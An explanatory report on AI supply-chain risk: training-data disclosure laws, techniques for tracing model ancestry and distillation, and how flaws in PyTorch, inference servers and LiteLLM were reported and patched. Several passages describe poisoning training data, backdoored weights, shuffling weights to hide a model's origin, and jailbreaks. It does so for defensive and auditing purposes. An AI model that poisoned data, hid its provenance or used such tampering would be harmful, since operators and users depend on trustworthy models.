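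The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. The highest grades went to smaller or publicly minded projects, such as Pleias's models and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+. The lab based these grades on its own reading of the law, and the AI Office may be more lenient.

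Some of the gaps it found in August would matter directly to an operator. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version. Common Crawl publishes a new version with each round of collection, so without the version nobody can tell whether a page poisoned in March could be in the data. No developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Google had published one summary for a family of models, whereas Anthropic and Mistral had written separate ones that often showed important differences between related models.

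The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that week that more than 30 companies, including developers that had published no summary, had received questions about copyright compliance.

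In California, the largest companies complied on time but disclosed little. The law firm Davis+Gilbert notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all posted their documents by 1 January. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the early filings from OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions and no details of specific datasets. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's document groups the data for all its systems under headings such as public material and data from partners, so a reader can't tell which model learned from which source.

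xAI, the maker of Grok, sued to block the law in December 2025. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak and to give up trade secrets, and that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law asks only for high-level facts about a product and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, so the duty to publish still applies.

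The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that removing certain data from training is probably the best safeguard against people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. It adds that outsiders can't tell whether a company has done so without disclosure. That is a good reason for disclosure in general, but summaries as broad as the first ones would not show whether a company had removed the data.

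The summaries would also be little help to the hospital group if it heard about the poisoned forum page. A small forum would probably not be among the top 10% of domains, and 250 planted documents are far too few to affect any figure in a summary. The group would have to ask its suppliers directly. The Commission recommends that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular website. An operator with a contract could demand the same information about any web address, along with the retrieval date.

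## Can a model's ancestry be recovered when nobody recorded it?

If the volunteer had posted the 4-bit copy without naming the medical vendor's model, the hospital group would have had to work out the parent from the file itself. This is often possible with access to the weights, because fine-tuning and quantisation usually leave most of them close to the parent's. An operator who can see only the model's answers can narrow the search but can seldom be sure of the exact parent. Finding out what data a model was trained on is even harder.

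### How much of the family tree is on record

Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Uploaders can name a base model in a field on the model's page, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* cites an earlier study by Horwitz and colleagues, which found that more than 60% of models had no documented parent.

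*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied the download history of 851,000 models, which account for nearly all downloads from Hugging Face. It mapped parentage for only 2,875 of the most downloaded ones. Paid annotators did this by hand because Hugging Face's own data often lacked the information. Those 2,875 models make up about half of all downloads.

In the study's most recent year, three groups that mainly convert other people's models into more convenient formats, often by quantising them, accounted for more than 22% of downloads.

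Operators may also care about ancestry for reasons other than flaws. Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's maker told two US House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. A customer with a similar policy would need to know that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, but if it uses Composer 2 only as a hosted service, it has no weights to examine.

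Tests for ancestry need different kinds of access, and each works better after some changes to a model than after others. Distillation, the last change in the table, means training one model on another model's answers.

| Change to the model | Comparing weights | Comparing outputs | Marks planted by the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Usually finds the parent, even after long training | Narrows the search to a few relatives | Newer marks weaken, older ones often vanish |
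| Merging | Can recover the mixture if the parents are on a list of candidates | Places merged image models between their parents | Newer marks survive, older ones fade |
| Quantisation | Can find the parent of a 4-bit copy | Works well at 8 bits, less well at 4 | Little evidence |
| Distillation | Finds nothing | Sometimes identifies the teacher | Little evidence |

### Comparing the weights

Training starts from random weights. Two models trained separately therefore end up with weights that don't correspond position by position, even if the models behave alike. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them. The simplest test measures this with cosine similarity:

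similarity = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / √(Σ *a*ᵢ² × Σ *b*ᵢ²)

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the weights at the same position in the two models. The result is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In one test by Bin Adil and Aamir, a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its full-precision parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

Their tool, modelDNA, avoids downloading whole models. It works as follows.

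1. It reads the header of the weights file to locate each table of weights.
2. It picks 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each large table. The choice depends only on the table's role, layer and size, so the tool samples the same positions in any two models of the same shape.
3. It downloads those blocks and a few small tables. For a model with 7 billion weights, this takes about two minutes and 100 to 300 megabytes, instead of about 15 gigabytes for the whole model.
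4. It compares the sample with stored samples from 37 well-known base models.
5. It turns the similarities into a probability that the model descends from each base.

The tool uses four measures of similarity. The first is the cosine similarity of the sampled weights. The second compares how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer, a pattern that changes little even after long further training. The third compares short lists of numbers that scale the signals inside each layer. The fourth compares singular values, which summarise a table of weights and stay the same when its rows and columns are reordered, so they help if someone has shuffled the weights to hide where they came from.

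If *x*₁ to *x*₄ are the four similarities, the probability is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*c*₀ + *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + *c*₃*x*₃ + *c*₄*x*₄))

Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the constants *c* on artificial examples and didn't allow negative values for *c*₁ to *c*₄, so a higher similarity can never lower the probability. If the tool can't compute one of the similarities, it uses the average for unrelated models. It reports a parent only when *P* is at least 0.90, and labels values from 0.50 up to 0.90 suggestive but not conclusive. Bin Adil and Aamir made the tool cautious because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match.

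They tested the tool on real models whose makers had documented the parent. It ranked the right parent first among eight candidates for all 13 models that they scored, and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66, which the tool would have reported as inconclusive.

They left two other models out of the score because they expected the tool to abstain. One was SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool reported no match, with a note that the layer counts differed. An operator who missed the note might wrongly conclude that SOLAR had no known parent.

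For the hospital group, a scan could probably identify the AI company's base model if it is one of the 37 in the database. It would not reveal the vendor's fine-tune, which is not in the database. The group could compare the two files directly, but Bin Adil and Aamir warn that rounding to 4 bits changes the weights about as much as a light fine-tune does. Similarity alone might therefore not show whether the volunteer quantised version 1 of the vendor's model, version 2 or the original base. Quantising each candidate and looking for an exact match, as Liu and Tsai did, would give a firmer answer.

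### Working out what went into a merge

Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents. If *y* is a sampled weight in the merged model and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the weights at the same position in the candidate parents, then

*y* ≈ *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*x*ₙ, with the shares *α* adding up to 1

Each sampled position gives one such equation, and modelDNA finds the shares that best fit all of them. The parents are usually fine-tunes of one base, so they are nearly identical and their shares are hard to separate. Requiring the shares to add up to 1 solves this, because the tool can then subtract the base from every model and work only with the changes each fine-tune made.

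Suppose fine-tune A changed two of the base's weights by +0.010 and +0.020, and fine-tune B changed them by −0.020 and +0.010. If the merged model differs from the base by −0.002 and +0.016, the only mixture that fits is 60% A and 40% B. The tool does the same with about half a million positions per table.

The creator of Monarch-7B, a merge of three models, published the shares as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, but still labelled the result ambiguous because the merging method had added a lot of random noise and two of the parents were very similar. In another merge, the creator had varied the mixture from layer to layer, and the tool's estimates for one set of tables had a correlation of 0.999 with the published curve.

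Someone has to supply the list of candidate ancestors, and an incomplete list gives misleading shares. When Bin Adil and Aamir left a model's true parent off the list, the tool assigned a share of 0.44 to one of the model's grandparents, though it did not classify the model as a merge.

The same calculation could probably show whether the volunteer had quantised version 1 or version 2 of the vendor's model. Rounding errors are as likely to point towards one version as the other, so they should largely cancel out over half a million positions. Bin Adil and Aamir don't report trying this on quantised copies.

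### Testing for a shared starting point

The probability modelDNA gives depends on the examples used to fit it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test whose error rate is derived mathematically instead. The test's null hypothesis, the assumption it is meant to disprove, is that the two models started from independent random weights.

The test relies on the order of the hidden units in a model's layers. A layer has thousands of units, each with its own row of weights. Their order is arbitrary, because shuffling the units along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Ordinary training doesn't reorder them, so a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order. In an unrelated model, unit 1 would resemble the parent's unit 1 only by chance.

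The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, using each unit only once. Under the null hypothesis, every possible pairing is equally likely. Even with just ten units, the chance that all of them would pair with their counterparts is 1 in 3,628,800. The test then measures how well the order agrees:

*r* = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ᵢ² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

Here *h* is the number of units and *d*ᵢ is the difference in position between unit *i* and its partner. *r* is 1 if the order is the same in both models and close to 0 if the pairing is random. The test uses *r* to calculate a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this close if the null hypothesis were true. It then combines the p-values from all the layers.

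Zhu and colleagues tested every pair among 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2 7B for a relationship. The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210, with p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁷. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens after Llama 2. The test also correctly found no sign of a relationship between two models that the researchers trained on the same data from different random starts.

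Someone hiding a model's origin could shuffle the units after fine-tuning, which defeats this test without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that pairs the units twice, using a different set of weights each time, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Any such shuffle has to move both sets of weights together, so the pairings still agree. This version also works on models of different sizes, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B each layer of two smaller Llama 3.2 models came from. Its results looked like proper p-values on 141 unrelated pairs of models, but they have no mathematical guarantee. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes another score that stayed stable when the weights were rewritten without changing what the model does.

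Random starting weights also affect behaviour. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that an untrained language model given random input predicts certain tokens far more often than others, and that which tokens these are depends on its starting weights. Faint traces of this bias survive training. Their test, SeedPrint, feeds random input to two models, finds the internal outputs that are unusually high in both, and checks whether these rise and fall together.

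SeedPrint could tell apart models that had different starting weights but had trained on the same data in the same order. It also linked Code Llama to Llama 2 after 500 billion tokens of extra training on code, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.002) than for a light fine-tune of Llama 2 on financial text (p ≈ 10⁻⁴¹).

### Judging by the answers

A model's behaviour is a less reliable guide to its ancestry than its weights are. Zhu and colleagues found that next-word probabilities differed more between Code Llama and its parent than between two independently trained models. It is easier to test whether a hosted model is the one its supplier advertises, because that only requires detecting a difference, while testing ancestry requires recognising a model after someone has changed it.

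Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, give each model 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and record the 20 tokens that it ranks as most likely to come next. For each sentence, they compare the lists *A* and *B* from two models by

overlap = (tokens in both lists) / (tokens in either list)

Two lists of 20 with 10 tokens in common have an overlap of 10/30, or about 0.33. The similarity of the two models is the average overlap across all 250 sentences. The main results use tokens from a layer near the end of the model. Tokens from the final output worked at least as well, and even the top five were useful, so an operator could run the test on a hosted model whose supplier reveals those five.

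To learn what the scores mean, the researchers measured 32 open-weight models whose relationships they knew. Models with the same vocabulary overlap somewhat on any question, so the researchers also calculated a score with this effect removed.

| Relationship | Average similarity | With shared vocabulary removed |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tune and its base | 0.39 | 0.33 |
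| Same family, different size | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Same developer, next generation | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models that share no weights have the highest average score. A high score may therefore mean that two models learned from the same data, not that one descends from the other. The categories also overlap, so Wu and colleagues advise using the test to narrow down the candidates.

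They tried this on five models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning other companies' models on answers from its own R1. The true base ranked first out of 33 candidates once and second four times. In those four cases, a close relative ranked first, such as another fine-tune of the same base. A model quantised to 8 bits had a similarity of 0.92 with the original, and one quantised to 4 bits had 0.82 to 0.85. The closest two different models in the pool scored 0.81, so a 4-bit copy is hardly distinguishable from a close relative.

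A base model's maker can run a stronger test if it recorded the order of its training data. Models fit recently seen text better, so the test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) checks whether a suspect model assigns higher probability to the later texts than to the earlier ones. If the maker shuffled the data randomly, an independent model should show no such pattern, even if it trained on the same texts. In tests on more than 40 fine-tunes, the p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases.

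Image generators also leave traces in the images they produce. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) reports that its method usually traced lightly modified generators to their base from small sets of images, but rarely worked for models heavily fine-tuned towards a particular style. Merged models fell between their parents.

### When one model learns from another's answers

A distilled model, or student, may have no weights in common with its teacher, so comparing weights can't connect them. Zhu and colleagues define such a pair as independent. An operator might still want to know which model was the teacher, because a student can pick up the teacher's traits from data that looks harmless, as in the experiment with number sequences.

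Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for signs that a student has become unusually good at predicting its teacher's text. They measure this by the loss, which is lower the more probable a model finds a text. Comparing losses directly doesn't work, because some teachers' writing is easy for any model to predict. They therefore use an earlier version of the student as a reference:

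score = (reference's loss on the teacher's text) − (student's loss on the same text)

Suppose an earlier version of the student has a loss of 1.9 on text from teacher A and 1.2 on text from teacher B, and the student's own losses are 1.4 and 1.1. Teacher A is the better candidate because the loss fell by 0.5 on A's text and only 0.1 on B's, although the student's losses alone would suggest B.

This method picked the right teacher out of four for all 19 students the researchers trained. Out of ten candidates, it also identified R1 as the teacher of all seven models known to have learned from it. In one experiment, the signal appeared after the student had trained on just 32 of the teacher's answers.

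It is harder to tell whether any of the candidates was the teacher. When the researchers set the threshold without any of the true teacher's students and then removed that teacher from the list, the test wrongly named another model in 5 of 19 cases. The method also needs the teacher's written reasoning. With only R1's final answers, it identified none of the students correctly, which is a serious limitation because many commercial providers hide their models' reasoning. The method also requires a suitable earlier version of the student and access to the probabilities the student assigns to text.

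### Marks planted by the maker

A maker can also train a model to give responses that only its descendants should share. Older methods train the model to give a fixed reply to a strange trigger phrase, in effect a harmless backdoor. *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model on more than 300 short texts about two invented families. To check a suspect model, the maker gives it the first half of each text and measures how closely its continuation resembles the second half.

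The score is 100% if the model's results on the private texts are completely separate from its results on ordinary ones, and about 50% if they do not differ. After further fine-tuning on three public datasets, marked copies of Llama 2 scored 62% to 98%, and marked copies of the Chinese model Qwen2.5 scored 92% to 100%. Two older trigger-based marks disappeared completely from Llama 2 after the same fine-tuning. The new mark also survived almost intact when a marked model was merged with a mathematics model.

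An unmarked copy of Llama 2 scored 55%, so the lowest scores are less impressive than they look. Scores for the older marks are on a different scale, where 0% means the trigger never worked.

Planted marks are mainly useful to makers who suspect someone has copied their model. The hospital group couldn't check for one without the private texts, and publishing those texts would make it easier for others to train the mark away. A maker also can't add a mark to copies that people have already downloaded.

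### Rare errors across millions of models

An error rate that is acceptable for one comparison can be too high for a search of all of Hugging Face. modelDNA's test included 107 unrelated pairs, which is too few to show that its error rate is very low. A tool that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs would have a 34% chance of making no mistakes on 107 of them (0.99¹⁰⁷ ≈ 0.34).

The table below gives the expected number of false matches, under the simplifying assumptions that the tool can compare every pair and nearly all pairs are unrelated.

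| Search | Pairs | False matches at 1% | False matches at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against its claimed parent | 1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Every repository against one base | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 3 |
| Every repository against 37 bases | 107 million | 1.07 million | 107 |
| Every repository against every other | 4.2 trillion | 42 billion | 4.2 million |

Suppose someone finds a flaw in a base model that has 5,000 descendants. A search with a 1% error rate that found all of them would also flag about 29,000 unrelated models, so only about one in seven flagged models would be at risk. A 1% error rate would be fine for the hospital group, which wants to check a single claim about a single file.

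With a proper p-value, the searcher can set a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false match across 107 million comparisons below 1%, the searcher would need to require a p-value below about 10⁻¹⁰ for each match. Zhu and colleagues' results easily meet this threshold. SeedPrint's match between Code Llama and Llama 2 has a p-value of 0.002, which would meet its usual threshold of 0.01 but not this one.

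The question of how often unrelated models look alike also came up in a dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model. In July 2025, an anonymous group published an analysis comparing it with Qwen2.5-14B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models in how the spread of their weights varies from layer to layer. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the figure for days before someone compared it with the usual range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The analysis then went offline, and no neutral party was able to repeat it.

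The figure of 0.927 is well above that range, which is good reason for suspicion. But it comes from one summary measure, and we can't tell from a range how often unrelated models might score that high. The evidence was much stronger for Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral. Zhu and colleagues compared it with Llama 2 70B and got a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷, but got 0.54 and 0.57 for two unrelated models of the same design.

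Comparing weights can also expose false claims about a model's quality or originality. In September 2024, the makers of Reflection-70B promoted it as a breakthrough fine-tune, but volunteers compared its weights with those of other models and showed that the claims were false. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that such investigations have depended on someone with the right skills having free time. They have published their tool, data and reference samples so that anyone can repeat a comparison.

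### What a finished model reveals about its training data

Even if the hospital group knew every ancestor of its model, it might still want to know whether any of them had trained on the poisoned forum page. Researchers try to answer such questions with membership inference, which relies on models tending to have a lower loss on text they trained on.

The simplest version measures the model's loss on the page and treats a low loss as a sign that the page was in the training data. But a model could have a low loss on a page of standard dosing advice without having trained on that page, either because the advice is easy to predict or because the model trained on another website's copy. A high loss wouldn't prove that the page was absent, because a page that appeared once among hundreds of billions of tokens might have had too little effect on the model to measure.

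Some methods try to correct for easy text. One divides the loss by how small an ordinary compression program can make the text, and another looks only at the words to which the model gave the lowest probability. Rawat and colleagues tried both, along with the plain loss, on the related task of identifying a student's teacher. All three methods failed every time for students of two of the three teachers. Comparing the model with an earlier version of itself worked far better, but the hospital group would need a version from before the maker added the page, and few makers publish one.

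It is easier to detect that two models share a large dataset. Wu and colleagues compared models that three organisations had trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. After removing the effect of shared vocabulary, they measured similarities of 0.35 to 0.43, against 0.15 for models with no documented relationship. If researchers found a serious problem in the Pile, this method could help identify models that may have used it, but it would not show whether a model had been trained on a particular page.

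When the training data is public, people can search it directly instead of inferring what it contains. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes the data behind its OLMo models, released OLMoTrace. This tool searches trillions of tokens of training data for long stretches of wording identical to a model's answer and shows the matching documents within seconds. If a model gave a wrong drug dose, a user could check whether the same sentence appeared in the training data and in which documents.

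A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, because the model may have learned the same thing from many others. The tool also misses documents that make the same claim in different words. Most operators can't use this approach because they don't have access to their model's training data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. A supplier that keeps its data private could still build such an index and search it on an operator's behalf.

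## How are flaws reported, and how is the software around a model patched?

An operator that knows what its system contains still needs to find out about flaws in those components. Researchers and software suppliers have a long-established system for reporting flaws, and it works fairly well for the programs that load and run models. Researchers and suppliers disagree about whether it should also cover the models themselves.

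### One flaw from discovery to fix

Many developers used PyTorch's weights-only mode to load pickle files from strangers because PyTorch's documentation described the mode as safe. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025), Ji'an Zhou found that a malicious file could run commands even in this mode. Every version up to 2.5.1 had the flaw, and version 2.6.0 fixed it.

People who find such flaws usually report them through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the supplier privately and give it time to prepare a fix before the flaw becomes public. When the PyTorch flaw became public as CVE-2025-32434 on 18 April 2025, the fixed version was already available, and operators only had to upgrade one package. Those that accepted only safetensors files faced little risk from the flaw.

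However, other software had relied on the same false assurance. vLLM, a popular program for serving models, had tried to fix its own loading flaw by turning on weights-only mode. Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* explains that this fix did not work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0. An operator could have installed the vLLM update, marked the flaw as fixed, and remained vulnerable until it upgraded PyTorch too.

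In January 2026, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) described a second flaw in weights-only mode, CVE-2026-24747, which Zhou had also found. A malicious file could corrupt the program's memory and possibly run an attacker's code. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists a package of PyTorch 2.6.0, the version that fixed the first flaw, as vulnerable to the second. Weights-only mode makes loading safer but doesn't guarantee safety.

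### How a scanner matches a flaw to an installation

Most operators learn of such flaws from a scanner, a program that compares installed software with published flaws. A scanner can't match software to a flaw from a CVE number alone, so databases add details. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) names three that people now expect in a full entry: a standard product name, a type of weakness and a severity score. The table shows the main details for the first PyTorch flaw, from GitHub's entry and from *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software.

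| Detail | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness type (CWE) | CWE-502, rebuilding objects from untrusted data | Groups flaws with the same cause |
| Product name (CPE) | Maker "linuxfoundation", product "pytorch" | Identifies the product |
| Package name (purl) | Site "pypi", package "torch" | Identifies the download |
| Affected versions | Everything before 2.6.0 | Shows whether an installation has the flaw |
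| Severity (CVSS version 4) | 9.3 out of 10 | Helps operators decide what to fix first |

Suppose the hospital group has a server on which staff try out new models. The scanner would check it as follows.

1. It lists the installed packages and finds torch 2.5.1.
2. It searches the database for flaws in a PyPI package named "torch".
3. It finds CVE-2025-32434 and compares the versions. Since 2.5.1 comes before 2.6.0, the server has the flaw.
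4. It reports the CVE number, the severity and the version that fixes the flaw.

The second step fails if the database has the wrong name. GitHub filed the 2026 flaw under the package name "pytorch", although people install PyTorch from PyPI as "torch". That entry lists only versions 0.1.2 and 1.0.2 as affected, both very old. PyPA's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026), published that July in Python's database of flaws, has the same package name and the same fixed version. A scanner that searched for "torch" would match neither entry, even on a server running a vulnerable version.

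### What a severity score measures

The usual severity score, CVSS, comes from a few judgements about the flaw. In version 3.1, if an attack affects only the flawed component, the formula is

score = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)) + 8.22 × *V* × *L* × *P* × *U*

The scorer caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. The first part measures the damage to confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*). The second part measures how easy the attack is, based on whether the attacker can work over a network (*V*), how complicated the attack is (*L*), whether the attacker needs an account (*P*) and whether a user has to do something first (*U*).

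Both PyTorch flaws got the worst value for everything except *U*, so the first part of the score is 5.87 for both and the second is 4.57 × *U*. PyPA's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025) scores the first flaw as needing no action by a user, so *U* is 0.85 and the score is 9.8 (critical). GitHub scored the second flaw as needing such an action, so *U* is 0.62 and the score is 8.8 (high). Both flaws require someone to load a malicious file, so the scorers seem to have disagreed only about whether loading a file counts as a user's action.

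Different scorers can rate the severity of the same flaw three points apart. The Hacker News (2025) reports scores of 6.3 and 9.3 for a flaw in Meta's software for running its Llama models.

A severity score also doesn't estimate how likely an attack is. Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* separately lists the predicted chance that attackers would exploit the first PyTorch flaw within 30 days as 0.00225, or about 0.2%. For the second flaw, the US agency CISA recorded in CVE Program's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) that it knew of no exploitation but that a successful attack would give total control. An operator that loads strangers' pickle files every day should still hurry to fix both, because the prediction doesn't account for that operator's habits.

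### Should models have CVEs?

A CVE identifies a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models rarely meet this definition, because most attacks on them exploit either the surrounding software or the way any model normally works. It proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it.

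The CVE Program covers vulnerabilities but not malicious components, so a backdoored model or poisoned dataset gets no entry. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues that such gaps are dangerous. The company wants a catalogue of AI security risks that connects to the existing system, so that security teams can use their existing tools.

Cattell and colleagues propose a wider category, the "flaw", meaning any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits. An independent panel would settle disputes about what counts as a flaw. The three proposals lead to different results for a code flaw, a tampered file and a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around a model's restrictions.

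| Case | NVIDIA | Palo Alto Networks | Cattell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading software runs an attacker's code | CVE for the software | CVE for the software | CVE for the software |
| Someone replaces the weights with a backdoored copy | Supply-chain checks, such as signatures | Entry in the wider catalogue | Flaw report |
| A jailbreak gets forbidden answers | At most, a CVE for the application | Probably an entry in the wider catalogue | Flaw report, if the stated limits rule out such answers |

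Nobody disputes the first case. PyTorch 2.6.0 protected operators against every file that used Zhou's method, whereas a list of individual malicious files would never be complete.

NVIDIA's position is less convincing for the tampered file. A signature check would reject the file only if the maker had signed the original, and it wouldn't help operators who had already installed the copy. They would need a warning that identified the file. NVIDIA accepts that a CVE may make sense when an attacker poisons a model during training, because the result is a specific set of weights that people can track. But someone who edits the weights after training also produces a specific file, and the remedy is the same. Both cases therefore seem to merit an identifier under NVIDIA's own second question.

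Such an identifier would be harder to use than one for a software package. The volunteer's 4-bit copy has a different hash from the medical vendor's model, so an entry with the vendor's hash would match the copy only through the parent listed in the hospital group's inventory.

NVIDIA has a better case on jailbreaks, because most models are open to them and a CVE would usually have no fixed version to list. Cattell and colleagues also accept that a single bad answer means little, since everyone expects models to make mistakes. They think a report becomes useful when it describes an easy way to cause the failure repeatedly. An operator could use that description to write a filter even if the supplier never changed the model. With a hosted model, though, nobody can reproduce the problem once the supplier has fixed it.

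The "flaw" category would also cover failures that involve no attacker. The hospital group's wrong dose for a children's medicine would not qualify for a CVE, because nobody has to exploit anything to cause it. Because the maker writes the statement of purpose and could exclude anything embarrassing, Cattell and colleagues would extend the limits to include common uses that the maker had not foreseen. In 2024 they were still planning a trial of the system.

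Past decisions about which flaws receive a CVE have been inconsistent. Proofpoint's email filter received one in 2020 because outsiders could use its scores to build a copy of the model and learn how to evade it. Limiting the information the product revealed reduced the problem, which fits NVIDIA's view that the weakness was in the application. Researchers also found a way past Cylance's AI malware detector, but CERT, a security coordination centre, issued only a notice, and the flaw received no CVE.

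*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a group of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. Roughly 2,000 (1.57%) concerned AI. About two thirds of those were ordinary flaws in AI software, and the rest involved attacks on models, such as poisoning or misleading inputs. Many attacks on models don't fit the CVE definition and never get an entry, so the small numbers don't mean that such attacks are rare.

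### Old flaws in the surrounding software

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code published with 52 open-source language models. Thirty-three of these projects listed the packages they needed in a standard file. In 25 of the 33 (75.8%), the list allowed at least one package version with a known vulnerability. Only 9 of the 52 projects (17.3%) had accepted a pull request (a proposed code change) that addressed a vulnerability.

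Half of the package upgrades in those pull requests came within 11 days of the fixed version's release, and the slowest took 502 days. The median covers only fixes that projects made, and most projects made none. The projects with the most fixes were also the most popular.

Of the requirements that pinned a package to one exact version, 19.8% pinned a vulnerable one, and 28.5% of the looser requirements allowed one. Pinning prevents unexpected changes, but it also keeps an old flaw in place until someone changes the pin. Sometimes nobody knows a change is needed, because half of the vulnerabilities in these packages stayed undisclosed for more than 56 months. The median in an earlier study of Python packages in general was 39 months.

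These figures probably overstate the danger, because a project may install a vulnerable package without using the vulnerable part. Liu and colleagues did not test whether each case was exploitable.

### Copied code

A scanner can't find a flaw by package name if developers have copied the faulty code into another project. Oligo Security found a case of this in inference servers, the software that serves models, and calls it ShadowMQ. Large models often run on several machines that send each other messages. Some inference servers packed these messages as pickle data and accepted them without checking who had sent them. Anyone who could reach the connection could send a message that ran commands on the machine.

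Oligo first noticed the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found nearly identical code in other companies' servers. The faulty file in SGLang, a widely used server, began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". When Oligo published its findings in November 2025, the projects were at different stages of patching.

| Software | CVE | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024, replaced pickle with a safer format |
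| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025, made a newer, safe engine the default |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025, added a check on who sent each message |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025, replaced pickle with a safer format |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | None | None |

Meta's patch didn't fix the flaw in the other five, and each supplier had to learn about it and write its own patch. A scanner wouldn't have warned an operator running SGLang, because the CVE for vLLM names a different product. A bill of materials wouldn't have helped either, since it lists the packages a program depends on, not the files its developers copied. Oligo also found thousands of connections of this type open to the internet. Some clearly belonged to working inference servers, though Oligo doesn't say how many were vulnerable. Operators can reduce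 the risk without waiting for a patch by blocking outside access to these connections.

### When the new version is the attack

Upgrading quickly is good advice for most flaws, but it exposed users of LiteLLM, the tool for sending requests to models, to malicious code. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, an already compromised security scanner used in LiteLLM's build process. The attackers apparently stole credentials there and uploaded the packages straight to PyPI. LiteLLM's public source code remained clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the malicious code.

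The packages searched each computer for passwords, cloud access keys and similar secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, found that version 1.82.8 also contained a file that ran automatically, even if no program called LiteLLM. When users reported the attack on the project's public page, someone using the owner's account closed the discussion and hundreds of bots flooded it with spam. FutureSearch concluded that attackers had very likely taken over the account. Operators therefore need some source of warnings besides the project.

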